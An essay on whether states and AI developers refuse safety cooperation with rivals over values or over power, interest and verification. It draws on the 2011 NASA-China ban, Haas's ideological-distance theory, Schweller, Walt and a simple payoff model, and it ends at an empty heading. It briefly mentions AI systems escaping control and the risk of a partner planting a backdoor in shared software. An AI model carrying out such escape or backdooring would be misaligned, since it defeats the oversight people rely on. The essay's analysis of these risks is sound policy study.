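# Whether AI developers and states withhold safety cooperation from rivals because of their values or form of government

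## What it means to withhold safety cooperation over values, and how to detect it

Safety cooperation between rivals is joint action, shared knowledge or mutual restraint meant to reduce a danger to both. The rivals may be states that fear a nuclear accident or companies whose AI systems could escape control. They often decline to cooperate, sometimes because of the other side's ideology, ethics or form of government (a value objection), and sometimes because of the balance of power, commercial interest or the difficulty of checking promises. Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about which of these reasons matters most, and the same disagreement now exists in AI policy.

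A case from space policy involves nearly all of these reasons. In April 2011 the US Congress barred NASA and the White House science office from spending money on any bilateral programme with China. Representative Frank Wolf, who chaired the subcommittee in charge of both budgets, wrote the clause. According to the Aerospace Corporation (2025), the ban also covered dealings with Chinese-owned companies and visits by Chinese nationals to NASA sites, with exceptions for activities that officials certified as posing no risk of technology transfer. Congress was not rejecting a particular safety measure, but the wording was broad enough to cover safety work.

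Wolf defended the prohibition by saying that the United States did not want China to take advantage of its technology and had "nothing to gain" from dealing with it (Physics Today, *US spending bill prohibits some US-China collaborations*, 2011). *Chinese journalists banned from space* (Appell, 2011) quotes a longer version of the remark, in which Wolf added that "it boils down to a moral issue" and asked whether his listeners would have had a bilateral programme with Stalin. The next month, in *Wolf Statement at U.S. China Commission Hearing* (Wolf, 2011), he gave a fuller list of reasons: the Chinese army ran the space programme, Chinese hackers had attacked his office computers, China's aerospace industry had supplied missile technology to Iran and North Korea, and the Chinese government jailed bishops and Tibetan monks.

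A strategist who cared only about protecting an American lead in rocketry could have written the same clause, and so could a campaigner who cared only about human rights such as religious freedom.

### Shared dangers and rising rivals

Discussions often conflate two situations that work differently. In one, an actor cooperates with a disliked rival against a danger that threatens both, such as a reactor accident. In the other, it joins a disliked third party to check a rising rival. The second is a form of balancing, which means arming or forming alliances to check a state that threatens to become dominant.

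The United States has cooperated with China both to counter a shared rival and to reduce the risk of accidents. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026), a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, writes that American officials in the 1970s valued scientific exchange partly as a way to normalise relations with Beijing and balance jointly against the Soviet Union. In the years that followed, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission worked with China on the safety and regulation of nuclear power plants, where the danger was an accident rather than a third state.

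A government that balances against a common enemy wants its partner to be strong, at least until that enemy is beaten. When the shared danger is an accident, the partner is itself the rival, so anything that strengthens it could be a disadvantage. The alternatives to cooperation also differ. A government that loathes its would-be ally may accept terms from a rising state or leave others to resist it, but no government can negotiate with an accident such as a meltdown. Much of the theory about values and cooperation comes from the study of alliances and may not apply to accidents. This includes Mark Haas's idea of ideological distance (how far apart two leaderships are in their political beliefs) and Randall Schweller's idea of underbalancing (responding too weakly to a dangerous power).

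In AI, the same state can be both a rival to hold back and a necessary partner. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argued that the United States should keep slowing China's progress, partly through restrictions on advanced chips. He also argued that pacing AI development worldwide would require China's cooperation (ABC News, *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*, 2026).

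### What each form of cooperation exposes

Refusing a conversation is very different from refusing an inspection, so the table orders the main forms of safety cooperation roughly by how much a participant exposes by taking part.

| Form | What the parties do | What a participant exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | Exchange views on risks | Its worries and priorities |
| Incident warnings | Tell each other about accidents or runaway systems | The fact of a failure, and sometimes a weakness |
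| Shared techniques | Hand over a safety method or device | Know-how that may have other uses |
| Joint testing | Examine systems together | What its systems can do and how they work |
| Mutual restraint | Give up or delay something | Its competitive position if the other side cheats, and its sites if inspectors come |
| Alliance | Promise to act together against a third party | Its plans and forces, and its freedom to stay out of a war |

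The order is approximate, since a warning about a grave accident can reveal more than a well-known technique does. The dialogue and the channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026 are at the low end. They involve no restraint, enforcement or verification, as War on the Rocks noted in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), and are better understood as voluntary steps to increase transparency. Even a hotline requires negotiation. The investor Stephen Wu, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wanted to know whether the text defines an "incident" and who staffs each end.

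Further up the scale of cooperation, it matters a good deal whether safety work can be separated from capabilities and secrets. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, cite American help with permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The United States could share basic designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s partly because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. AI safety work is often harder to separate in this way. Training a model on human feedback makes it both safer and more capable, and testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon draws on information that governments guard.

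Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks in safety cooperation between rivals: it may advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose sensitive information, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They judge that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification research and common protocols than on shared infrastructure or joint testing. Beliefs about a rival's regime matter most for the fourth risk, because whether a partner would plant a backdoor depends on its intentions, while any competitor could pick up capabilities or secrets, whatever its politics.

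A developer or state that worries about helping a rival more than itself is worried about relative gains, meaning what it gains from a deal compared with what its rival gains. If a shared technique improved American models by 10% and Chinese models by 20%, both countries would be better off, but a US government that feared losing its lead might still refuse to cooperate.

Verification means checking that the other side is keeping its promises. For AI, it might involve confirming where a data centre is or how much computing power went into a training run. Inspections carry a risk, because inspectors in a data centre could learn about the hardware and its vulnerabilities. Negotiators can limit that risk by agreeing in advance what an inspector may see. Bucknall and colleagues point out that under the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights over members' territory, aircraft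 could carry only certified sensors of a set resolution, and the observed country could inspect the plane before it flew.

Fear of leaking secrets is a good reason to refuse joint testing but a poor reason to refuse a meeting, so an actor that refuses even to talk probably has another motive, though not necessarily an ideological one. Zhao (2024) reports in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* that Chinese officials have increasingly insisted that China and the United States stabilise their political relationship before addressing nuclear issues. Beijing could take that position out of resentment, or because withholding talks gives it leverage in other disputes.

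### A two-player example

A small calculation helps separate the possible causes. Two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to cooperate on a safety measure or hold back, without knowing the other's choice. The table gives A's payoffs, and B's are the mirror image.

| | B cooperates | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 4 | 0 |
| A holds back | 3 | 2 |

Both rivals do best if both cooperate. But if only one does, it has paid for the safety measure or given up its lead and got nothing in return. In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis traced this problem to the absence of any authority above states. He wrote that policies that reward everyone when others cooperate "may bring disaster if they do not".

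Let p be A's estimate of the probability that B will cooperate. If A cooperates, it gets 4 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so it can expect 4p. If A holds back, it gets 3 with probability p and 2 otherwise, so it can expect 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2. A should therefore cooperate if 4p ≥ p + 2, which means p is at least 2/3, or odds of two to one or better that B will cooperate.

Distrust of B's regime lowers A's estimate of p. Suppose A thinks that a government without a free press or independent courts can break a promise quietly, so it puts p at 0.5 instead of the 0.8 it would give a democracy. A then refuses to cooperate. It may have no moral objection to B and be acting only on a forecast of B's behaviour, which can be right or wrong.

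Distaste lowers A's payoff from cooperating with B, whatever B does, because the deal lends B respectability, angers voters, or seems wrong in itself. If c is the size of that reduction, the condition for cooperating becomes 4p − c ≥ p + 2, so p must be at least (2 + c)/3. With c at 0.5, the threshold rises from 0.67 to 0.83. Once c exceeds 1, A refuses even if it is certain that B would keep its word. Wolf's complaint that a major human rights abuser does not deserve the reward of cooperation is an example of distaste.

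Weak verification can prevent a deal even between rivals who don't object to each other's values. Suppose inspectors would catch cheating early enough for a lone cooperator to withdraw with a payoff of 1 instead of 0. If p is the probability that the rival cooperates, the expected payoff from cooperating becomes 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1, and the threshold for cooperating falls to p = 1/2. An actor that puts p at 0.6 would accept the deal with inspectors but refuse it without them.

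The remaining cause is temptation. If the payoff for holding back alone is 5 instead of 3, because the side that keeps racing while the other pauses wins the market or the arms race, then A can expect 3p + 2 from holding back. Cooperation would require p ≥ 2, which is impossible for a probability, so no level of trust is enough. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by holding back whatever the other does. Only a change in the payoffs, such as a penalty for cheating or the prospect of future deals, can make cooperation worthwhile.

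Concern for relative gains can produce the same deadlock with the original payoffs. Suppose A subtracts a quarter of B's payoff from its own. Mutual cooperation is then worth 4 − 1 = 3 to A, the same as holding back while B cooperates, so cooperation is only as good as refusal if A is certain that B will cooperate. If A gives B's gains any more weight, it never cooperates. Fairly mild rivalry can block cooperation here because the gap between the original payoffs of 4 and 3 is small.

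Jervis's general conclusions fit the same table. In the abstract of *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, he argues that cooperation is more likely when being exploited does little harm and exploiting others brings little gain, when mutual cooperation is valuable and its absence very harmful, and when each side expects the other to cooperate. The value of mutual cooperation also depends on whether both sides see the same danger. *China is scared of AI* (Chan 2026) argues that Chinese companies and policymakers think runaway self-improvement in AI is still a long way off, and so have little reason to join a slowdown. In the example, an actor that doubts the danger might value joint action at 3 instead of 4. It would then need p = 1, and so would refuse even a partner it trusted and admired.

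Distrust and distaste are easy to confuse because both are value objections when they rest on the other side's regime. An offer of verification can help distinguish them. Suppose two actors both put p at 0.6, and one also has a distaste of 0.5. Both refuse at first. Once inspectors are included, the actor without distaste needs a p of only 0.5 and accepts, while the other needs 0.75 and still refuses. Real negotiators don't have such exact numbers, but an actor's continued refusal as verification improves is evidence about its motives.

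### Why stated reasons do not settle it

Officials' public arguments often fit this scheme. *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that in September 2026 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, rejected a mutual AI slowdown with China because "we don't have trust and we can't verify". He said the United States should not "hand the whole ball game to China". Taken at face value, his argument rests on a low p, no inspectors and a very bad payoff for the lone cooperator, and not on distaste.

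Stated reasons can't be taken at face value, because people choose them for an audience and can use moral language to hide self-interest. *Wolf Shirks Responsibility for Effects of China Ban*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, points out that Wolf supported a visit to China by NASA's administrator in 2006 but imposed his ban after another administrator went in 2010. The Communist Party ruled China in both years. By 2010, however, a Democrat had replaced a president from Wolf's own Republican Party, and China's space programme had grown. Either change might explain Wolf's reversal better than the moral argument does. On the other hand, Kulacki (2011), in *Getting China Right*, concluded from the subcommittee's hearings that Wolf's concern for human rights, above all religious freedom, had prompted the ban. Kulacki opposed the ban and thought it probably unconstitutional, so he had no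 obvious reason to flatter Wolf.

Technical language can also hide hostility. Many Americans believe that China built its nuclear weapons mainly by stealing American secrets. Hecker calls that belief "politically convenient" and thinks it underrates China's own scientists. An official who holds it can refuse any exchange by citing the risk of leaks, without mentioning communism. Beijing has a similar suspicion. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) reports that a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster warned before the 2026 talks that discussions of AI safety could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Sometimes a speaker cites both a rival's form of government and its capabilities in one phrase. In his September essay, Amodei called China "the autocratic country with by far the most advanced AI capabilities".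 Those words alone don't show whether a change of regime or a loss of capability would do more to change his policy.

### The test for the later cases

A better test is whether the same actor would have cooperated with an equally powerful and equally verifiable rival whose values it shared. Equal power holds constant the temptation to cheat and the worry about relative gains, and equal verifiability holds constant the difficulty of checking. If the actor would have cooperated, values made the difference, through distrust or distaste. Otherwise they did not, however often the actor cited them.

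No historical case offers the exact comparison, so we have to look for near matches. One kind compares the same pair of states at different times. From 1963 the US National Academy of Sciences tried to revive scientific cooperation with China but made little progress. Hecker writes that the Chinese preferred groups closer to their own political views, such as the Federation of American Scientists, which often criticised American nuclear policy. This preference looks like an objection over values, and may well have been sincere, but it gave way after President Nixon's visit in 1972, when the Communist Party was still in power and both governments wanted help against Moscow.

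Disagreement within one government is also useful evidence. Wolf complained that John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser, had told Congress that the administration did not intend to comply with the ban. China was equally powerful and equally hard to inspect for both men, so power and verifiability cannot by themselves explain why Holdren wanted to cooperate and Wolf did not. Their beliefs about China or their party interests might explain the difference.

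Closed governments tend to be harder to inspect, so regime type and verifiability are correlated. A refusal over lack of inspection counts here as a verification problem, even when the rival's political system is what keeps inspectors out. An actor may also have more than one sufficient reason to refuse. If Wolf would have banned cooperation on military grounds alone, he would have done so even if China had a liberal government. The test would then show that values made no difference, even though he meant what he said about the bishops. The remedy is to also ask whether the actor would have refused a partner whose values it disliked but from which it had much to gain and less to fear.

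A comparison with Russia partly answers this question for the NASA ban. Wolf's clause named only China. NASA kept working with Russia, a nuclear rival that also had a poor human rights record, on the International Space Station, where each side relied on the other's hardware. Wolf may have judged Russia less harshly than China, but the United States plainly had something to gain from working with Russia.

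## The view that ideological hostility blocks cooperation

Mark Haas, a political scientist at Duquesne University, has developed the most detailed version of the view that political beliefs decide which governments fear each other. Realists, who explain foreign policy mainly by the distribution of power, expect a state to fear its strongest rival. In *The Ideological Origins of Great Power Politics, 1789–1989* (2005), Haas argued that fear also grows with ideological distance, whatever the balance of power. According to Redd's (2007) review of the book, Haas claims that the further apart two countries' leaders are ideologically, the more likely they are to see each other as threats both to their power at home and to their countries' security. Haas applied the theory to five historical cases.

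In *Ideologies and International Relations*, Haas (2012) defines an ideology as "leaders' preferences for ordering the political world", meaning the goals they value most and use to justify their rule. He compares leaderships by their domestic goals: representative or authoritarian institutions, a capitalist or socialist economy, secular or religious values, and equal standing for ethnic groups or the advancement of one of them. Leaderships that agree on these points are ideologically close, and those that disagree on most of them are far apart. The method only ranks these distances, so a historian can say that Britain in 1950 was closer to the United States than to the Soviet Union, but not by how much.

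Haas compares the ideologies of leaderships rather than countries, so an election or a coup can change the ideological distance between two states overnight, even if their armies stay the same size. He also expects parties within one country to disagree about foreign threats, and he counts evidence that they do among his most important findings. For instance, liberals and reformers in Muslim-majority states are often much less hostile to the United States than other groups in the same countries, even when they strongly oppose American policies.

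### How distance turns into fear

Haas and Nau (2022), in *Political Worldviews in International Relations*, describe three ways ideological distance makes a rival look more dangerous: leaders expect conflict, fear that the rival's ideas will spread, and misread its signals.

Leaders expect conflict because they guess at a rival government's intentions from how it rules at home. In late 1945 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, told President Truman that there was "too much difference in the ideologies" of the United States and the Soviet Union for a long-term programme of cooperation. Lenin similarly expected Germany, which was cooperating with the Soviet Union in the early 1920s, to become a ferocious enemy once their aims diverged. Soviet leaders tried to export revolution there despite strong material reasons to stay on good terms.

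A leader who thinks this way discounts a rival's good behaviour. In the two-player example above, a record of kept promises would normally raise A's estimate of how likely B is to cooperate. If A believes that conflict is inevitable, it will treat the same record as a lull, so small confidence-building steps may do very little to raise its estimate.

Haas and Nau also argue that ideology determines how much a rival's power matters. President Clinton once said that the European Union would surpass the United States economically one day, but that if the two belonged to a group with common values, "who cares!" On this view, the weight that A gives to B's gains in the earlier example depends on their ideological distance, and could be close to zero between friendly democracies. Concern about relative gains and objections to a rival's values would then not be separate explanations for a refusal,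 because A would worry less about falling behind an equally powerful rival that shared its values.

Leaders also fear contagion, because an opposing ideology's success abroad may embolden its supporters at home. Weak governments have more to lose from this. After liberal revolutions in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan in the 2000s, Vladislav Surkov, an adviser to President Putin, called the spread of such changes to Russia a "very real threat". In 2011 Saudi Arabia sent troops to help Bahrain's king suppress protests, because Saudi leaders feared that a successful revolution there would inspire one at home. In the two-player example, this fear makes cooperation less attractive even with a partner that is certain to keep its word. Distaste has the same effect, but the motive here is self-preservation rather than moral disapproval.

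The last mechanism, misreading, bears most directly on safety cooperation, because it can lead a state to dismiss even a simple warning. In the spring of 1941 Britain tried to tell Stalin that Hitler was about to attack him. Stalin and his associates thought the warnings were a desperate attempt to drag the Soviet Union into the war. Haas and Nau attribute this misreading to ideology, but it might have happened anyway. Britain was losing and would have gained enormously from a war between Germany and the Soviet Union, so a liberal government in Moscow would also have had reason to be suspicious.

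Their account of détente, the easing of US-Soviet tension in the 1970s, has a similar weakness. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger hoped that steady negotiation over common interests would create habits of restraint. Soviet leaders wanted to make the rivalry less dangerous while continuing it. Haas and Nau follow the scholar Raymond Garthoff in blaming the collapse of détente mainly on these different understandings and on each side's failure to notice them. But they acknowledge that détente produced several noteworthy agreements. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev's ideology ruled out ending the rivalry, but he still wanted to make it safer. In a 1972 speech, he said that the struggle between capitalism and socialism would go on and that he wanted it free of war and of an uncontrolled arms race.

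Haas and Nau have better evidence in cases where the most feared state was not the strongest. American leaders worry far more about North Korea than about Britain or France, which are much stronger and also have nuclear weapons. Between 1815 and 1848 the great monarchies of Europe feared weak liberalising states such as Naples more than they feared each other. A realist can explain some of Haas and Nau's other examples. After 1945 Western Europeans feared the Soviet Union more than the United States, even though American troops were on their soil, but the Soviet army was close by and America was an ocean away. In Stephen Walt's rival theory, states respond to threats and not to power alone, and proximity is part of what makes a state threatening. It is harder to explain the fear of Naples by geography or military strength.

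Fear of a rival's ideology can also lead a state to act in ways that justify the rival's fear of it. Leaders who believe that a foreign regime is the root of the danger have a reason to replace it, so a government that suspects its negotiating partner of wanting to overthrow it may be right. Haas cites a count by the political scientist John Owen, who found that states have used force more than 200 times since 1500 to change or preserve another country's political system.

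### When ideological enemies ally

Haas wrote in a 2012 essay that ideological enemies can ally but need particularly strong incentives to do so, and that their differences often delay an alliance or end it early. Allowing for such alliances is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because a defender can explain any alliance between enemies by a strong enough incentive and any failure to ally by ideology outweighing the incentive.

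Haas tried to remove this looseness in an article, *When Do Ideological Enemies Ally?* (2021), and a book, *Frenemies* (2022). He calls an alliance between ideological enemies against a shared military threat a frenemy alliance. The threat gives the members a reason to cooperate, but their ideological differences discourage it. Whether the threat outweighs those differences depends on how the differences are arranged among the countries involved and on regime vulnerability, meaning how exposed each government is to ideological change or revolution at home.

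A secure government can ally with an ideological enemy without much fear that the enemy's ideas will spread, but a vulnerable one has to choose between the country's safety and its own. *Враг моего врага* ("The enemy of my enemy"), a Russian review of Haas's book (Eryashev and Makarycheva 2022), describes his example of France before the First World War. France was a republic and Russia an autocracy, but French parties of the right and centre did not see the alliance with the tsar, which took shape in 1891–92, as a danger at home. They used it against the socialists, telling voters that France could not do without the alliance and so could not risk a government of the left.

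The arrangement of differences involves three states: A, which makes the decision; B, its potential ally; and C, the threatening state. A and B are always ideological enemies, but the ideological distances between A and C and between B and C vary.

If a threatening state is ideologically closer to a country than the country's potential ally is, the country will be tempted to join the threatening state instead of resisting it, which scholars call bandwagoning. Italy moved towards Britain and France in 1934, when Hitler was trying to absorb Austria. By 1936 Mussolini had come to see how much he and Hitler had in common, and they coordinated their policies in the Spanish Civil War and formed the Axis.

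If B and C are about equally distant from A in ideology, the theory predicts that A's leaders will split, decide slowly and send inconsistent signals to both sides. Details of doctrine then matter more. In the 1930s, for example, some members of the British elite pointed out that the Nazis, unlike the communists, did not reject capitalism.

A state becomes likely to ally with another whose ideology differs from its own when a third state's ideology differs even more. Saudi Arabia and the United States had little in common politically, but during the Cold War the Saudi monarchy saw Soviet communism as the greater ideological enemy.

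The ideological distance between B and C also matters. When the two are close, A fears that they will combine against it and tries hard to win B over. When Russia and Germany were both conservative monarchies, France made wide concessions to Russia in regions that mattered to the tsar and deepened economic ties with it. When B and C are far apart, A may expect them to fight each other and leave B to bear the burden of opposing C, a strategy called buck-passing. Britain and France found this strategy attractive in the 1930s because Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union seemed such bitter enemies.

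These arrangements overlap. Republican France was roughly as far ideologically from the tsar as from the German emperor, so equal distance alone would predict hesitation. On Haas's theory, France acted because the two monarchies might have joined forces. Eryashev and Makarycheva note that a threatening state can also stress ideology to keep its opponents apart.

When the shared danger is an accident, there is no C, so only regime vulnerability matters. A meeting between reactor engineers probably does less than a military alliance to make a foreign ideology respectable. If so, Haas's reasoning implies that ideology should obstruct technical safety work less than it obstructs alliances.

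### China and the United States, 1972–79

Haas calls the alignment of China and the United States against the Soviet Union a "tipping-point" case, in which ideology delayed an alliance that eventually formed. China and the Soviet Union became bitter enemies in the 1960s, and their troops fought on the border in 1969. Nixon went to Beijing in 1972, but the United States and China did not establish full diplomatic relations until January 1979. If a common enemy were enough to bring them together, they should have moved faster.

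Haas concentrates on China's alliance policy, and the order of events in Beijing fits his theory. Mao died in September 1976, the leading radicals were in prison a month later, and Deng Xiaoping's economic reforms began in December 1978, just before China and the United States established official relations. By then, China's leaders had moved closer to the American position on at least one of Haas's domestic questions, the economy.

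Other obstacles disappeared in the same years, though. The two sides had to settle the future of America's defence treaty with Taiwan. The Watergate scandal destroyed Nixon's presidency, and Washington was pursuing détente with the Soviet Union, which China wanted to resist. These obstacles would have slowed a deal even if the Chinese leadership had been less radical, although the Taiwan dispute was itself left over from a war between communists and their opponents. The delay also affected some forms of cooperation more than others. Hecker's account of scientific exchange shows that contacts between scientists revived after Nixon's visit, years before the governments completed their alignment.

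### Turkey and Israel, 2009–10

Haas's "breaking-point" case is the failed alliance between Turkey and Israel. The two countries worked together against Iran and Syria in the 1990s, when secular generals had great influence over Turkish foreign policy. The AKP, a party with Islamist roots led by Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, won power in 2002, and the alliance collapsed in 2009–10. Here the ideological change clearly came before the break, so the quarrel can't have caused the change.

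The gap of seven or eight years is a problem for a simple version of the theory. A defender could reply that the AKP needed time to reduce the generals' power. But the common threat had also weakened, because Turkey's relations with Syria had improved greatly since 1998. The quarrel also had immediate causes. Israel fought a war in Gaza in the winter of 2008–09, and in May 2010 its commandos killed Turkish activists in a raid on a Turkish ship bound for Gaza. Ideology helps explain how strongly Erdoğan's government reacted to the war, but a secular government would also have protested the killing of its citizens.

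Turkey and Israel restored full diplomatic relations in 2016, while Erdoğan was still in power. By then Turkey had become isolated in the region. They did not rebuild their old alliance, so ideology may still have limited how closely they cooperated, but it no longer kept them from dealing with each other.

### Schweller and divided elites

Randall Schweller, a realist at Ohio State University, thinks realists have neglected domestic politics. His article *Unanswered Threats* (2004) introduced the idea of underbalancing, and he expanded the article into a book of the same name (2006). A state underbalances when it does too little, or nothing, against a "dangerous and unappeasable aggressor", and its help would be essential to deterring or defeating that aggressor. A small state that leaves the work to stronger ones is therefore not necessarily underbalancing.

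Schweller explains the behaviour with four domestic variables:

- Elite consensus is agreement among leaders about whether a threat exists, how serious it is and what to do about it.
- Elite cohesion is the absence of lasting divisions within the leadership, whether partisan, religious, ideological or bureaucratic.
- Social cohesion is the solidarity of the wider society.
- Regime vulnerability, for Schweller, is a government's lack of legitimacy and of the capacity to make its policies stick.

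As Stangler (2012) explains in a review of the book, elite consensus and cohesion mainly affect whether a state is willing to balance. Social cohesion and the strength of the regime affect whether it can raise the money and soldiers to do so. Schweller combines these variables into five causal paths to underbalancing. In one, a fragmented society and a vulnerable regime together threaten to break up the state. He applies this path to Argentina and Brazil before their war with Paraguay in the 1860s.

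Ideology enters the theory mainly through elite cohesion. Herrington (2012), in another review, notes that divided elites may disagree about which of several rising states is more dangerous and "about with whom the state should align". If half the ministers in a cabinet fear X and want help from Y, while the other half fear Y and want help from X, the government could end up allying with nobody. The outcome would be the same as if the ministers had refused on principle, even though every one of them was willing to work with a foreign power.

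According to Haas, a united conservative government might refuse a communist ally. Schweller would expect a united government to respond to a threat better than a divided one, whatever its beliefs. He treats fascist states as the best examples of regimes that can mobilise a whole society for foreign policy. In his theory, conflict between ideologies at home hurts a state, and a potential partner's ideology matters only because domestic factions disagree about it.

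France between 1877 and 1913 shows how such a conflict works. Herrington counts at least six factions in Schweller's account of the years before 1898, among them royalists and republicans, Catholics and anticlericals, and supporters and opponents of colonial expansion. Republicans were reluctant to spend more on the army because they feared a stronger military would help the Church and the royalists regain power. After 1898 the Church and the royalists lost their political influence, the economy grew quickly, and France began to balance against Germany more effectively.

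Schweller and Haas disagree about part of this period. France allied with Russia in the early 1890s, in the middle of the years when Schweller says it was too divided to balance properly. Schweller could answer that a treaty without enough military spending is still underbalancing. But deep ideological division at home did not prevent France from allying with a country that had a very different form of government.

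Stangler's main objection is that underbalancing is easy to diagnose with hindsight. Leaders at the time did not know which aggressors would turn out to be unappeasable, and Schweller admits it is hard to infer intentions from behaviour. Schweller says his framework can be used in real time, but Stangler is not fully persuaded. The objection is stronger for dangers that have not yet appeared. If a government declines to join other states in guarding against a possible AI disaster, nobody can tell from the definition alone whether it is underreacting or has judged the risk correctly.

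### Measuring distance separately from hostility

Haas's theory would be circular if he measured ideological distance by how much two leaderships distrusted each other and then used that distance to explain the distrust. This is a real risk with his evidence, because leaders often express ideological differences and distrust in the same sentence. When Byrnes told Truman that ideology ruled out long-term cooperation, he may have been stating the cause of his hostility or offering a respectable justification for it.

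In *The New Liberalism*, Princeton political scientist Andrew Moravcsik suggests that a theory can use identities to explain foreign policy as long as it does not treat them as products of short-term dealings between states. Haas's definition meets this standard in principle because it rests on what leaders want at home, which a researcher can establish without reading their views of foreigners. The Turkish case also meets it, because the AKP's outlook was known years before the alliance ended.

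The Chinese case is much harder for the theory to explain. On institutions, the economy and religion, China in 1972 was plainly closer to the Soviet Union than to the United States. Under the theory, it should have leaned towards the Soviet Union despite the Soviet threat, but it aligned with the United States. Eryashev and Makarycheva credit Haas with a theory that evidence could in principle refute, and their example of such evidence is a state allying with an ideological opponent against an ideologically similar aggressor. China's alignment with the United States looks very much like such a case.

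A defender of the theory could say that Chinese leaders saw Soviet communism as a betrayal of the true doctrine and therefore as the more dangerous ideology. This may be right about Mao, who had objected to Soviet ideology since the late 1950s. But Chinese attacks on Soviet doctrine grew fiercer as relations worsened, so a measure of ideological distance based on them would partly reflect the state of relations. The defender could instead accept that the Soviet Union was ideologically closer and say that an extreme military threat eventually outweighed ideology. That fits the delay, but it brings back the vagueness that the theory was meant to remove.

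Measuring ideological distance also requires deciding how much weight to give each part of an ideology. The Nazis accepted private property but abolished parliamentary government, so their distance from a British Conservative depended on which of the two he cared about more. A historian who tries to settle this from what politicians said about Germany and the Soviet Union risks again inferring the distance from the hostility. More generally, Eryashev and Makarycheva think Haas has not fully solved the problem of measuring ideology and perception, although they credit him with reducing it by comparing whole states rather than individual politicians.

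Ideological distance also does not explain some quarrels between leaders who believed nearly the same things. In the 1950s and 1960s, President Nasser of Egypt was as harsh towards fellow Arab nationalists who would not follow his lead as towards the Arab monarchies. An ideology that calls for a single leader or centre can turn fellow believers into competitors, whereas liberal democracies accept each other's independence.

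Haas's best answer to the charge of circularity is to compare parties within one country. In the 1930s, British and French conservatives and socialists faced the same German and Soviet armies, and their domestic programmes were on record. Haas and Nau report that most of the socialists wanted an alliance with Moscow, while the conservatives resisted one. The comparison is imperfect because a party in opposition can demand an alliance without negotiating its terms. Surveys avoid that difficulty by asking people about their own politics separately from their views of other countries. *The Ideological Peace* (2026) finds that people see foreign countries that share their left-wing or right-wing ideology as less threatening, and are less willing to support sanctions or force against them.

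## The view that power, interest and verification decide

Realists can accept that leaders fear and dislike opposing ideologies and still deny that this explains much of what governments do. They think states work with regimes they loathe when they need the help and can check what the other side is doing, and that states often fail to cooperate even with friends when they can't check.

### Alliances against the greatest threat

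Stephen Walt developed this argument for alliances in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987). In his balance-of-threat theory, states ally against the country that threatens them most, which may not be the strongest. Slantchev's (2001) review of the book lists four sources of threat: a state's total power, its geographic proximity, its offensive military capability and the aggressiveness of its intentions.

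Walt tested the theory on Middle Eastern alliances between 1955 and 1979. He found that external threats were the most frequent cause of alliances, and that states allied against a threatening state far more often than with it. Governments in the region cared little about the global balance between the superpowers and allied mainly against their neighbours.

In 1955, for example, the Saudi monarchy sided with Nasser's Egypt, a revolutionary republic, against Iraq, which was then also a monarchy. Iraq was seeking regional leadership through the Baghdad Pact, a Western-backed alliance that the Saudis feared. Nasser's success then made him look more dangerous than Iraq, and by 1957 Saudi Arabia and Jordan had left him and sided with Iraq. None of these countries changed its form of government in those two years. Ideology can explain the second alignment, which united three monarchies, but not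 the first.

Older cases look similar. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, cites the Thirty Years' War, in which Catholic France joined two Protestant states, Sweden and the Dutch Republic, in opposing the Habsburgs, who were also Catholic.

Walt found a modest link between ideology and alignment, mostly in the superpowers' alliances with regional states, but he thought this link exaggerated ideology's influence. The Soviet Union backed "progressive" governments, but those governments also shared its opposition to Western power in the region, so common interests might have produced the same alliances. The United States supported monarchies as well as democracies.

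Governments of the same type were most inclined to ally with each other when they were fairly secure, when their ideology did not require them to give up sovereignty, and when a rival movement threatened their legitimacy. The first condition implies that a partner's values matter less as the external danger grows. The third partly supports Haas, because it resembles his idea of regime vulnerability.

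Lebovic (2004) argues in *Unity in Action* that Walt underrated ideology. He analysed two databases of reported dealings between governments, together covering 1948 to 1993, and found that Israel's main Arab adversaries were more united than divided into the 1970s. In his view, Arab nationalism made it hard for any leader to break ranks over Israel. But these governments also faced the same enemy, so a threat theory would predict much of this unity too.

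The 1930s are a harder case for Walt. The review essay *Alliances, balance, and stability* (1991) concludes that the decade's diplomacy does not support his claim that balancing predominates, though the decade was hardly typical. Walt replied that Hitler's intentions were ambiguous before the Munich agreement of 1938 and that the democracies responded vigorously after March 1939. In *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994), Schweller found this reply convincing. Buck-passing could also explain the democracies' delay without relying on ideology.

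Schweller complained that Walt had defined bandwagoning too narrowly, as giving in to a threat. States often join the stronger side in the hope of sharing the spoils, even when nobody is threatening them. Mussolini's turn towards Hitler, which Haas attributes to ideological closeness, could have been a bid for territory.

### Relative gains between friends

Balance-of-threat theory covers alliances against a third party. Realists point to other obstacles to explain why states may not cooperate on shared dangers such as accidents, and these obstacles can arise even between states with the same values.

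Haas and Nau argue that concern for relative gains fades between like-minded countries, as Clinton's remark about the European Union suggests. A realist would answer that if a country helps a friendly neighbour to overtake it, the neighbour will still be stronger after an election brings in a less friendly government.

Relative gains do not fully explain why rivals withhold cooperation, though, because the parties could adjust the deal. If a shared safety technique helped China more, the United States could ask for something else in return. European powers once expected any of them that gained land to let the others make compensating gains. Even a state determined to stay ahead should prefer an agreement that preserves its lead to a far more expensive arms race that does the same. Something other than relative gains must therefore prevent these bargains.

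### Why a rising power cannot bind itself

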